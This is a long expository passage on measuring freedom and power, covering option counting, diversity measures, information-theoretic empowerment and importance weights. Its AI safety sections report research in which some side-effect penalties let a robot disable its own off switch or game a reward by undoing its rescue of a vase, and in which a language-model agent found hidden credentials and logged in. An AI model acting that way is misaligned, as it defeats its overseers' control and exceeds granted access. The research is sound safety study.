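But not knowing which of two options is better is different from knowing that they are equally good. To be cautious, we could leave {x} and {y} unranked and compare sets only when one contains the other. Foster describes that approach as severely incomplete, and counting as profoundly arbitrary. Both criticisms are fair. Containment can't rank an agent with two options against an agent with ten thousand different ones, although almost anyone would bet on the second. Counting can, but when we know so little about the options, its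 ranking is better understood as a bet than as a measurement.

The argument also assumes that the agent does the choosing. Foster considers what happens if someone or something else does. Suppose an agent has two options, worth 10 and 8 to it, and gains a third worth nothing. If the agent chooses, it loses nothing. If the option is picked at random, the average value falls from 9 to 6, and if a mortal enemy picks, the agent gets 0 instead of 8. Foster also mentions Walter Bossert's point that the theorem leaves out the risk of an agent choosing a bad option by accident. For example, a pilot might press a newly added cockpit button by mistake.

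### Three dreadful options and three excellent ones

Amartya Sen's main objection to the counting rule is that it counts three dreadful options the same as three excellent ones. In one of his examples, he wants to walk home from the office, and he compares being able only to hop home on one leg with being able only to walk normally. Sen thought it absurd to call him equally free in both cases. Klemisch-Ahlert makes the same point with a more serious example, in which one option guarantees a person adequate food and the basic liberties, while the other means starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties. She denies that having only the first option gives a person the same amount of freedom as having only the second.

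Sen objects to the no-choice axiom. If every option, taken alone, ties with every other, independence implies that the set of three dreadful options ties with the set of three excellent ones. Ranking the excellent set higher while keeping independence requires at least one excellent option, taken alone, to rank above a dreadful one.

Nor can one keep the no-choice axiom and add a little sensitivity to quality. In 1982, Jones and Sugden considered options that every reasonable person would rank the same way. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding "walk" to {hop} should then increase freedom, while adding "hop" to {walk} should make no difference. With the no-choice axiom, this gives

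{walk, hop} ≻ {hop} ~ {walk} ~ {walk, hop},

so the set offers more freedom than itself. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* finds a similar conflict between five plausible conditions on the value of freedom of choice, one of which is that a single option offers none of it.

People seem to treat how much freedom they have and how much it benefits them as separate questions. In *Freedom counts*, most participants judged freedom by the number of options, but participants used a wide variety of rules to judge welfare. A person can consistently say that three dreadful options give as much freedom as three excellent ones but are much worse to have.

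If a measure of power is meant to show how well an agent can do for itself, Sen is right that counting options is inadequate. One remedy is to rank sets of options by the person's own preferences, but people may adapt those preferences to what they can get, as *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* discusses.

If power is instead the ability to influence what happens, the no-choice axiom looks much more plausible than Sen's examples suggest. An agent with exactly one option, which it can't refuse, influences nothing, however good or bad the result. A governor who can choose which of three villages to flood has a worse choice to make than one who can choose which of three villages gets a hospital, but not obviously less power, because both have the same control over which village is affected.

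The independence axiom is harder to defend on this view of power because it treats a new option as adding something even if that option leads to almost the same result as one the agent already has.

### Red buses and blue buses

Pattanaik and Xu noticed this problem themselves, and van Hees recounts their example of a train, a blue car and a red car. By the no-choice axiom, {train} ~ {blue car}. Adding the red car to both gives {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}. But a traveller who can choose between a train and a car seems to have more choice than one who can choose only the colour of the car.

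*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) quotes Thomas Aquinas making the same point. Even if an angel is worth more than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are worth more than one angel and one stone.

The measurer could count the two buses as a single option by describing the options more coarsely. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a systematic way to do this. The measurer judges whether each pair of options is similar, then sorts the set into as few groups as possible, such that all options within a group are similar to each other. The score is the number of groups. A red bus, a blue bus and a train form two groups, so they score 2, the same as one bus and a train.

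The rule is easy to apply, but it allows no degrees of similarity. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus score the same as a blue train and a glass of red wine, because the rule treats both pairs as dissimilar. A small change in an option can also change the score sharply. If trains count as similar when they leave no more than ten minutes apart, departures at 9:00 and 9:10 form one group, but moving the second to 9:11 doubles the score. If no two options are similar, every option forms its own group and the rule gives the ordinary count.

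### Measuring the spread of a set

Another approach measures how far apart the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert represents each option as a point in a space. A job, for example, might have one coordinate for hours and another for pay. She then takes the convex hull of the points, which on a flat chart is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new option adds freedom if and only if it lies outside this region.

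One of her reasons is that people often choose repeatedly. A worker who can work zero or eight hours each day can average four hours over two days, so adding a four-hour option doesn't extend the range of averages. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, complains that her axioms are less basic than one might like. One of them nearly states the rule itself, since under it a new option adds value exactly when it lies outside the hull.

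Van Hees tests the rule on freedom of speech by placing political opinions on a line from left to right and comparing two countries. One lets people express only the two extremes, and the other also lets them express many of the views in between. Both sets of opinions have the same hull, so the rule assigns the countries equal freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express. Van Hees replies that a country allowing everything except the extreme right would then offer less freedom of speech than one allowing only the extremes. The objection is convincing because someone with a moderate view can't express it by alternating between the two extremes.

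The rule works better when an option is a lottery and the agent can choose at random. Marta's chance of arriving on time was 90% by train and 75% by car. Suppose a bus now offers an 82.5% chance. She could already get that chance by tossing a coin to choose between the train and the car. The bus lies inside the hull of her existing lotteries, so it adds nothing to her ability to influence the probabilities, even though she has one more option.

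Coordinates require a lot of information, and Bervoets and Gravel try to use less. They think biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but not that the difference is exactly twice as large. So they use only a ranking of pairs from most to least dissimilar, and compare sets by the most dissimilar pair in each. In their transport example, walking and taking the train differ most, followed by driving and walking, then cycling and taking the train. The set {foot, train} therefore ranks above {bike, car, train}, which seems reasonable.

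It also ties with the set containing all four means of transport, which does not. Bervoets and Gravel admit that their rule's biggest weakness is that it ignores everything except the most dissimilar pair. They suggest breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pair, then the one after that. But even with tie-breaking, a set of two very different options beats a set of a thousand whose most dissimilar pair is slightly more similar.

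The trouble comes from one of the axioms. If a set A is at least as diverse as B and C combined, B and D combined, and C and D combined, the axiom requires A to be at least as diverse as all three combined. This prevents variety from building up as a set gains more options. Together with two milder axioms, it leads to the rule of comparing sets by their most dissimilar pairs.

### Why distance is hard to build into the axioms

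A more cautious repair would keep the no-choice axiom and change only independence. If two sets tie and the same option is added to both, the set farther from that option should rank higher. If one set already ranks higher, it should stay higher when the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. Van Hees shows that this change can lead to a contradiction, even though it seems to be what the two-bus example requires.

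The rule needs a distance between an option and a set, and the obvious choice is the distance to the set's nearest member. Van Hees's examples of evenly spaced options include holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. By the no-choice axiom, {1} ~ {4}.

Suppose we add the three-week holiday to both {1} and {4}. It differs by two weeks from the holiday in {1} but by only one week from the holiday in {4}, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. If we then add the two-week holiday, it differs by one week from the nearest member of either set, so the ranking doesn't change and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

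We can start again from {1} ~ {4} and add the same two holidays in the opposite order. The two-week holiday is further from {4} than from {1}, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of each set, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. This contradicts the earlier result that {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

Van Hees argues that the contradiction arises because the distance to the nearest member ignores all the other members. He gets a similar contradiction from the distance to the furthest member, which has the same flaw. A measure of variety therefore needs to consider how a new option relates to everything else in the set.

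### An effective number of options

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, offer a formula that does this. They devised it for ecologists, who had been using indices on which six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different species. For each pair of species i and j, the user supplies a similarity Z<sub>ij</sub> between 0, for nothing in common, and 1, for identical. The user also supplies p<sub>i</sub>, the share of the community that belongs to species i. In the simplest version of their measure, which they call diversity of order 0, the result is

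D = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> / (Zp)<sub>i</sub>, where (Zp)<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> Z<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>j</sub>.

The quantity (Zp)<sub>i</sub> is the average similarity between species i and a randomly chosen member of the community, so it measures how ordinary the species is. Unusual species contribute more to the total.

If we give every option in a set an equal share, the shares cancel out, and each option counts for 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the options, including itself. Suppose the red bus and the blue bus have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0 to the train.

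- The red bus counts for 1/(1 + 0.9 + 0), or about 0.526.
- The blue bus counts for the same, about 0.526.
- The train counts for 1/(0 + 0 + 1) = 1.

The total is about 2.05. Leinster and Cobbold call a result like this an effective number, because a set of S equally common and completely dissimilar items scores S. The three options therefore offer slightly more variety than two completely different ones. Without the red bus, the total would be 2, so the red bus adds only about 0.05. A ferry with nothing in common with the other options would have added 1.

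| Similarity of the two buses | Effective number of options |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2 |

This measure satisfies the no-choice axiom, since any single option scores 1, but it violates independence. A set containing only a train and a set containing only a blue bus both score 1. Adding a red bus to each raises the first score to 2 but the second to only about 1.05.

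It also handles the Greek holidays. Suppose similarity halves with each week's difference in length, to 0.5 for one week and 0.25 for two. Then {1, 3} scores 1.6 and {3, 4} scores 1.33. Adding the two-week holiday brings both to 1.64, as it should, because each set now consists of three consecutive lengths. The new holiday adds only 0.04 to the first set's score, because it falls between two existing options, but 0.31 to the second's, because it extends the range of lengths.

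The measure still needs care because Leinster and Cobbold designed it for populations. Other versions of their formula, such as those of order 1 and order 2, give common species more influence. With equal shares, one bus and the train score 2, but adding the second bus lowers the score to about 1.96 at order 1 and 1.875 at order 2, because two thirds of the list is now buses. A lower score makes sense for an ecosystem that one kind of species has come to dominate, but an agent doesn't lose options when a second bus starts running.

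Even the order 0 version can fall when an agent gains an option. A bus and a train that have nothing in common score 2. If the agent gains a tram with a similarity of 0.5 to each, the bus and the train count for 1/1.5 each and the tram for 1/2, so the total falls to 1.83. One fix is to choose the shares that make the total largest, instead of making them equal. The total then never falls, because the old options can keep their shares while the new one gets none. The tram adds nothing, much as an intermediate option does under Klemisch-Ahlert's rule, and the two buses and the train still score 2.05.

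### Who decides what is similar

The arithmetic doesn't show where the figure of 0.9 came from. Carter's physical measure is meant to make such judgements unnecessary. Two buses that follow the same road to the same stop share nearly all their effects, so the second adds only a little freedom.

Carter's critic Shnayderman argues that this doesn't capture what people mean when they say a more varied set of options offers more freedom. They mean that the options differ in significant ways, and which differences are significant depends on values. Shnayderman concludes that Carter's theory can't account for diversity properly, and that this casts serious doubt on any attempt to measure overall freedom without value judgements.

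The bus example supports Shnayderman. The colour of a bus is trivial to most passengers, but to a courier told to board only the red one, it matters more than anything else about the journey. The physical difference between the buses is the same in both cases. Conversely, two roads to the same town may run through quite different places, and so differ greatly on Carter's grid, yet a traveller may not care which one she takes.

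People can still agree on a measure of similarity once they know what it is for. Leinster and Cobbold let the user choose, so genetic similarity can be used to measure genetic diversity, and functional similarity to measure functional diversity. A transport planner could compare journeys by arrival time, cost and chance of cancellation, and another planner using the same definitions would get the same figures. In Carter's terms, such a measure is value-free, although the decision to include arrival time and leave out colour is not value-independent.

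When the agent's goals are unknown, the measurer could call two options similar if they lead to the same outcomes with nearly the same probabilities. This criterion at least concerns what the agent can bring about, but the measurer must still decide whether "arrives on a red bus" and "arrives on a blue bus" are the same outcome.

A plain count also depends on a judgement about how different the options are. Van Hees proves that the counting rule satisfies his distance-sensitive axioms only if every two options are equally far apart. In Leinster and Cobbold's terms, counting two buses and a train as three options means giving the buses a similarity of 0, though 0.9 would be more accurate for nearly any passenger.

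## Counting options that unfold over time

Most agents choose repeatedly, and each choice changes what they can do next. Counting every possible sequence of actions overstates such an agent's options, because many sequences lead to the same state.

A robot on a large square grid can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay put. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 sequences, but these lead to only 13 different cells because some sequences end in the same place. For example, "north, then east" ends in the same cell as "east, then north", and five sequences end where the robot started (staying put twice, or going out and back in any of the four directions).

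If the robot starts in a corner, where moving into a wall leaves it in place, it still has 25 sequences, but they lead to only 6 cells, and 11 of them end in the corner. Counting sequences gives the corner and the open position the same score, even though the robot can reach more than twice as many cells from the open one.

The remedy is to count reachable states, the situations the agent can bring about within a stated number of steps. This again means choosing a level of description, like counting Ana's cities instead of her routes. Counting reachable states ignores how the robot gets to a cell, which is fine if the robot delivers parcels but not if it paints a line on the floor as it goes.

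### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that also works when actions are unreliable. An agent's empowerment is the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry into its later situation. The measure treats actions as messages and the resulting situation as what arrives. If an observer who sees only where the agent ended up can infer a lot about what it did, its actions made a difference. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as quantifying "the options available and visible to the organism".

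The formula is

E = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S is the situation afterwards. H(S), the entropy of S, measures in bits how uncertain S is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and n equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> n bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once we know what the agent did. The maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities to the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it usually does.

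Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction, also called *Empowerment*, show what happens without noise. Each sequence then has exactly one result, so H(S | A) is zero, and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S). The agent gets that value by making every reachable state equally likely, which gives

E = log<sub>2</sub>(number of reachable states).

The robot's empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or 3.70 bits, in the open and log<sub>2</sub> 6, or 2.58 bits, in the corner. If it picked its action sequences at random, they would carry only 3.54 bits in the open and 2.11 bits in the corner, because too many sequences end at the starting cell.

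Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it ranks positions in the same order as the count itself. If the robot can also leave a lamp on or off, independently of where it goes, the number of reachable states doubles to 26 and its empowerment rises by one bit.

In the original definition, S is what the agent later senses. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that a robot can push. If the robot can see the box, its empowerment is highest near the box, because two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the robot can't see the box, pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. This is a drawback for measuring power, because an agent can do damage it can't see. Letting S stand for the state of the world instead avoids this problem.

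### When actions misfire

Suppose a clerk must record each insurance claim as accepted or refused, and the software saves the opposite of what she enters 10% of the time. If she enters each answer equally often, H(S) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once we know what she entered is

H(S | A) = −0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 − 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 ≈ 0.47,

so her choice carries about 0.53 bits. With reliable software it would carry 1 bit, and with software that saved an answer at random it would carry none. A plain count gives two reachable outcomes in all three cases.

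An agent with more choices can also have less control. Suppose another clerk has four answers to choose from, but the software saves the intended one only 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. Her choice carries 0.08 bits, much less than the first clerk's.

The first clerk gains more control if she can check the screen and correct a wrong entry once. The record is then wrong only if the software fails twice, which happens 1% of the time, so her empowerment rises to 0.92 bits. Making a second entry without checking the screen would not help, because the software gets the last entry wrong 10% of the time regardless of what she entered before.

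Salge and colleagues call a plan that reacts to what happens "closed-loop" and a sequence fixed in advance "open-loop". Most of the work they review uses open-loop sequences because these are easier to compute. Using them understates the power of any agent that can adapt, such as Marta, who plans to take a taxi if the train is cancelled.

### How far ahead to look

The number of sequences grows much faster than the number of cells they reach.

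| Steps | Sequences | Cells reachable in the open | Cells reachable from a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |
| 2 | 25 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| 3 | 125 | 25 (4.64 bits) | 10 (3.32 bits) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 21 (4.39 bits) |

The open position leads at every horizon here, but a longer horizon can reverse a ranking. Suppose a seaside terminus has trains to eight villages, which have no trains to anywhere new. A junction has trains to two towns, each with trains to ten new places. Counting the option of staying put, a traveller can reach 9 places within one stop of the terminus and 3 within one stop of the junction. Within two stops, she can reach 23 places from the junction but still only 9 from the terminus.

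A horizon that is too short misses most of what matters. With a horizon of one step, a robot in the middle of a small room has the same empowerment as one in an open field. A horizon that is too long can also hide the differences between positions. In a maze of 100 connected cells, a robot with enough steps can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which no position is better than another for an agent that can do everything from everywhere.

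Between these extremes, the measure can be informative. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment over five steps in a ten-by-ten maze. It ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 reachable cells in the worst position and 46 in the best. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to all the other cells in the maze, including those more than five steps away. Looking a few steps ahead can therefore give some information about the longer run, at least where the surroundings are much the same throughout. It fails when something important, such as a movable box, lies just beyond the horizon.

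The measurer has to choose a horizon that suits the purpose of the measurement, since no formula gives the right one. If the question is whether a robot can get out of a building before the fire doors close, the horizon is the time until they close. When the purpose doesn't determine a horizon, the measurer can repeat the count at several horizons, as with levels of description, and report any reversals.

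### Do babies have more power than adults?

One objection to measuring power by raw options is that it ranks babies above adults. A newborn might still become a gymnast, a surgeon or a monk. Every later decision rules out some options, so by this measure a person can only lose power with age.

A small example shows when the objection works. Suppose a life has three stages. A child can end the first in 2 ways, a young person can end the second in 4, and an adult can end the third in 10, and every combination makes a different life.

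| Stage | Complete lives still open | Results open in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 | 2 |
| Youth | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4 |
| Adulthood | 10 | 10 |

If we count complete lives, the objection is correct, and it applies to everyone, not only babies. The lives still open after a decision are a subset of those open before it, so the count can never rise. A prisoner released early gains nothing, because lives that include early release were already on the list. Nobody can ever gain power on this measure, so it is no use for comparing people at different ages.

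Counting what the person can bring about in the current stage reverses the order, and the adult comes out ahead. The premise that every decision closes something off also fails once we count situations instead of histories. A robot that walks from the corner into the open raises its two-step count from 6 to 13, and it can still walk back. (Closing off options isn't always a loss in any case, since a bargainer may gain by committing herself.)

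The objection still has some force over a fifty-year horizon, because a newborn may well have more careers within reach than a sixty-year-old. That seems a fair description of the newborn's prospects, but few people would call it power, partly because the baby doesn't know how to reach any of these careers. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A baby's objective empowerment over fifty years may be very large while its subjective empowerment is close to zero. Much of its future also depends on its parents, whose decisions affect its empowerment much as noise does.

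### Penalizing an AI system for what it puts out of reach

Reachable states are also used in AI safety. A reward for carrying a box across a room gives a robot no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward when the robot makes states unreachable, so that the designer doesn't have to list every object the robot should avoid damaging.

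They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ<sup>N</sup>],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over its possible plans, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99 and a state eleven steps away about 0.90. Distant states therefore fade gradually instead of dropping out at a fixed horizon. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there.

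The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline b, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

d(s; b) = (1/n) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where n is the number of states. Taking the maximum with zero means that gains can't cancel losses. Suppose there are ten states, and the robot could reach eight of them from the baseline. It can still reach eight now, but it has lost two of the old ones and gained two others. Its empowerment is 3 bits either way, so a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 2/10, or 0.2.

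Krakovna and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty on small grids. In one, the robot's shortest route to the goal required pushing a box into a corner, where it could not be moved again. A slightly longer route required only pushing the box aside. A cruder penalty was based only on whether the robot could return exactly to the baseline. Neither push allowed this, so both incurred the maximum penalty and the robot took the shorter route. With relative reachability, it took the longer, safer one.

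The baseline mattered as much as the measure. When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, some versions rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

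Another test compared outcomes with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. Penalties that counted only lost options let the robot disable its own off switch, while penalties that also counted gained options did not. A designer worried about an AI system gaining power therefore can't rely on a measure that counts only lost options.

### A remote control and a key

A prisoner whose television has 1,024 channels can use her remote control to put the cell in 1,024 different states, which is 10 bits. A key to the cell door would let her have the door open or shut, which is perhaps 1 bit, but almost anyone in her position would prefer the key to the remote.

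Looking further ahead helps, since with a day outside she could reach thousands of places, while the remote would still offer 1,024 channels. But we can always add more trivial details. If the remote also sets the volume to any of 64 levels, the channel and volume settings together give 16 bits. If the state of the cell includes the order in which she watched the channels, the total grows with every press.

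*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an exact example of this failure. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. A robot, which doesn't know the goal, decides which controls work.

- If the robot turns on a board of seven switches, it blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices, so there are 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 possible histories and the person's empowerment is 9 bits.
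- If the robot turns off the switches, the person can reach any of the goals. She can do so at any of the three steps, or never, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories and her empowerment is 3.70 bits. (That this equals the figure for the grid is a coincidence.)

A robot built to maximize the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and she would never reach her goal.

The connection does hold in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person who can reliably attain many distinct goals can't have low empowerment, because her actions must affect the outcome. So low empowerment is evidence of low power, but high empowerment may come from the switches.

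They also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, so none of the control was useless in the way that control over the switches is. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and an index of how attainable the goals were averaged only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Empowerment also doesn't account for whether controls do what their user expects. If the insurance software always saved the opposite of the clerk's answer, her choice would carry a full bit again. That value is right if she knows about the fault, since she can enter the opposite of what she wants, but otherwise she gets every claim wrong.

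### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

An AI agent that browses the web can reach too many states to list, so researchers estimate empowerment from records of what agents do. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained a neural network to match later observations to earlier ones, both with and without knowing the agent's action. The estimate is higher when knowing the action improves the matching more.

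They estimate "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum from the formula and uses the agent's actual behaviour. It therefore measures the control that the agent exercises, which may be much less than the control it has. For example, a robot that always walks north has no effective empowerment, however much open ground surrounds it, because its actions never vary.

On two puzzles small enough for exact calculation, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Song and colleagues then ran four models, all now well behind the frontier, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. In three of its four areas, models with higher estimated empowerment did better at the tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth area, online shopping, showed no such relationship, possibly because reasoning about prices was harder than finding the right page.

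Two failures resemble the prisoner's remote control. On tasks set in a copy of Reddit, one model went to real external websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it finish any task. On a set of customer-service tasks where every model failed more than 90% of the time, smaller models had higher estimates than larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

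In another experiment, the estimates did detect something like a key. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on another page. One model found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. (True empowerment is never negative, but the approximation can be.) Nobody had programmed the system to treat logging in as important, so a monitor of this kind might flag an agent gaining access that its developers had not thought to list.

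### Training assistants to empower people

If developers can estimate empowerment, they can also train an assistant to increase someone else's empowerment. This is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried this with assistants that suggest code as a programmer types.

The Empower method trains a coding assistant on existing programs. It picks a random point in a program, uses a language model to score how predictable the following text is, and selects the longest continuation that stays above a set level of predictability. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop, so it fills in the routine parts and the programmer takes over where the program could go several ways.

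In a double-blind study, 18 people used both Empower and an untrained assistant whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78% preferred Empower. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long, so participants may have preferred it just for that reason. But in tests with a simulated programmer, Empower produced correct programs more often than any of the baselines, including ones limited to short suggestions.

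The link to empowerment is fairly loose. Ellis and colleagues use unpredictability as an approximate upper limit on how much the programmer's next choice can affect the program. A variable's name may be hard to predict yet make no difference to what the program does, so the method can treat a trivial choice as important. They tested it only on competitive programming problems, where such errors may matter less than in ordinary software.

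Helping one person can also take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to raise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability.

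| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Bystander loses: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any drop, however small. An assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders might therefore score around 50%, so most of these figures are hard to interpret. The exception is the 96%. An assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the two people came close. The one that maximized the user's empowerment had less reason to do so, because its calculations already allowed for a bystander moving at random.

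The assistant caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there. In another, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum weights the two people equally, and the measure itself provides no way to tell whether that weighting is right.

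## Weighting options by importance

A key to her cell is worth more to a prisoner than a television remote, because getting out matters more than changing channels. Counting her options misses this difference because it weights them all equally. A measure that reflects such differences needs an importance weight for each option, and someone has to supply those weights.

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, included importance among five things on which the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend:

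- how many possibilities are open to her
- how easy or hard each of them is to carry out
- how important they are in her plan of life, compared with each other
- how far deliberate human acts open and close them
- what value her society, and not only she herself, puts on them.

He gave no formula for combining these. A measurer can use probabilities to account for how easy or difficult each option is, and can ignore the part played by human acts when measuring power rather than freedom. That leaves two sources of weights, the person's own plans and the values of the people around her, which may support different weights for the same option.

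### Traffic lights and religion

Charles Taylor's 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* gives the best-known argument for weighting options by importance. Taylor compares Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Only a minority of Londoners worship in public, mostly once a week, while traffic lights hold up nearly everybody every day. The lights therefore probably prevent more acts than a ban on public worship would. Counting acts alone would make Albania the freer country, which Taylor considers absurd, because religion matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not.

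Invented figures for one resident's week show how a weighted sum reverses the ranking.

| | Weight of each option | Society with traffic lights | Society with a ban on worship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction without stopping | 1 | 20 options | 60 options |
| Attending worship | 100 | 5 options | 0 options |
| Plain count | | 25 | 60 |
| Weighted sum | | 520 | 60 |

The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. If each act of worship has weight *w*, the first society scores 20 + 5*w*, so it leads whenever *w* is more than 8.

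The example is weaker than it looks as a comparison of the real countries, because Communist Albania also stopped its citizens from owning cars and, with few exceptions, from going abroad. A count of everything people could do might well have put Britain ahead without any weights, but it would have been right by luck. If a country exactly like Britain banned worship and removed enough traffic lights to keep the total number of options the same, the count would show no loss of freedom.

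Taylor's example leaves open what the weights measure. A ban on worship might remove more freedom than a traffic light does, or the same amount of a more valuable kind. Garnett asks whether the liberty to vote for the party of one's choice counts for more than the liberty to buy the ice cream of one's choice and, if so, whether it counts as more *liberty*.

### Adding up the options or taking the best

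Foster imagines Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. Suppose she ranks teaching second and office work third, and the weights are 6 for engineering (E), 4 for teaching (T) and 3 for office work (O). She can take only one job.

The weighted sum is 7 for {T, O} and 6 for {E}, so {T, O} ranks higher, although Jill would rather have engineering as her only option than choose between the other two. The sum counts both T and O, but she can take only one job. Weighted sums work much better for options that people can use together or in turn, such as a library, a park and a swimming pool, than for careers.

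Weighting options also requires a good deal of information. Economists often represent preferences by utility numbers, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change what the person prefers, but it can change which set of options has the larger total. If E, T and O have weights of 6, 4 and 1, {E} totals 6 and {T, O} totals 5. Adding 5 to every weight raises the totals to 11 for {E} and 15 for {T, O}, which reverses the ranking. The measurer therefore has to fix a zero point by deciding what sort of option would add nothing to a set.

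Economists more commonly value a set by the utility of its best option alone, which they call the set's indirect utility. By this rule {E} scores 6, {T, O} scores 4, and the set of all three jobs scores 6. Only Jill's ranking of the jobs matters, because any numbers in the same order would rank the sets the same way.

Foster derives this rule from four conditions. Under one of them, a set that is at least as good as each of two others is also at least as good as those two combined. Counting options breaks this condition, since {E} ranks equal to {T} and to {O} but below {T, O}. The condition is sensible for somebody who will end up with one job, because if neither teaching nor office work is better than engineering, having both on offer doesn't help.

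The rule ignores every option except the best one. If Jill's society barred her from every occupation except engineering, her best option, the rule would show no loss. Berlin explains why this is a flaw when he sets out John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. He argues that blocking every door but one, "no matter how noble the prospect upon which it opens", denies that a person has a life of her own to live.

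### Combining quality with quantity

Several rules take into account both the quality of the best option and the number of options. The simplest averages the two. Foster scores an option's quality by the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself, so engineering scores 3, teaching 2 and office work 1. The set {E} therefore scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and {T, O} scores (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

Averaging the number of options in a set with the quality of its best option can reverse the ranking of two sets when both gain the same option. In Foster's example, one set has three options, the best of quality 7, and another has four, the best of quality 5. The first set scores higher, 5 to 4.5. If both sets then gain the same new option, of quality 8, the scores become 6 and 6.5, and the second set scores higher. The new option is now the best in both sets, so they differ only in number, and the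 second set still has more options.

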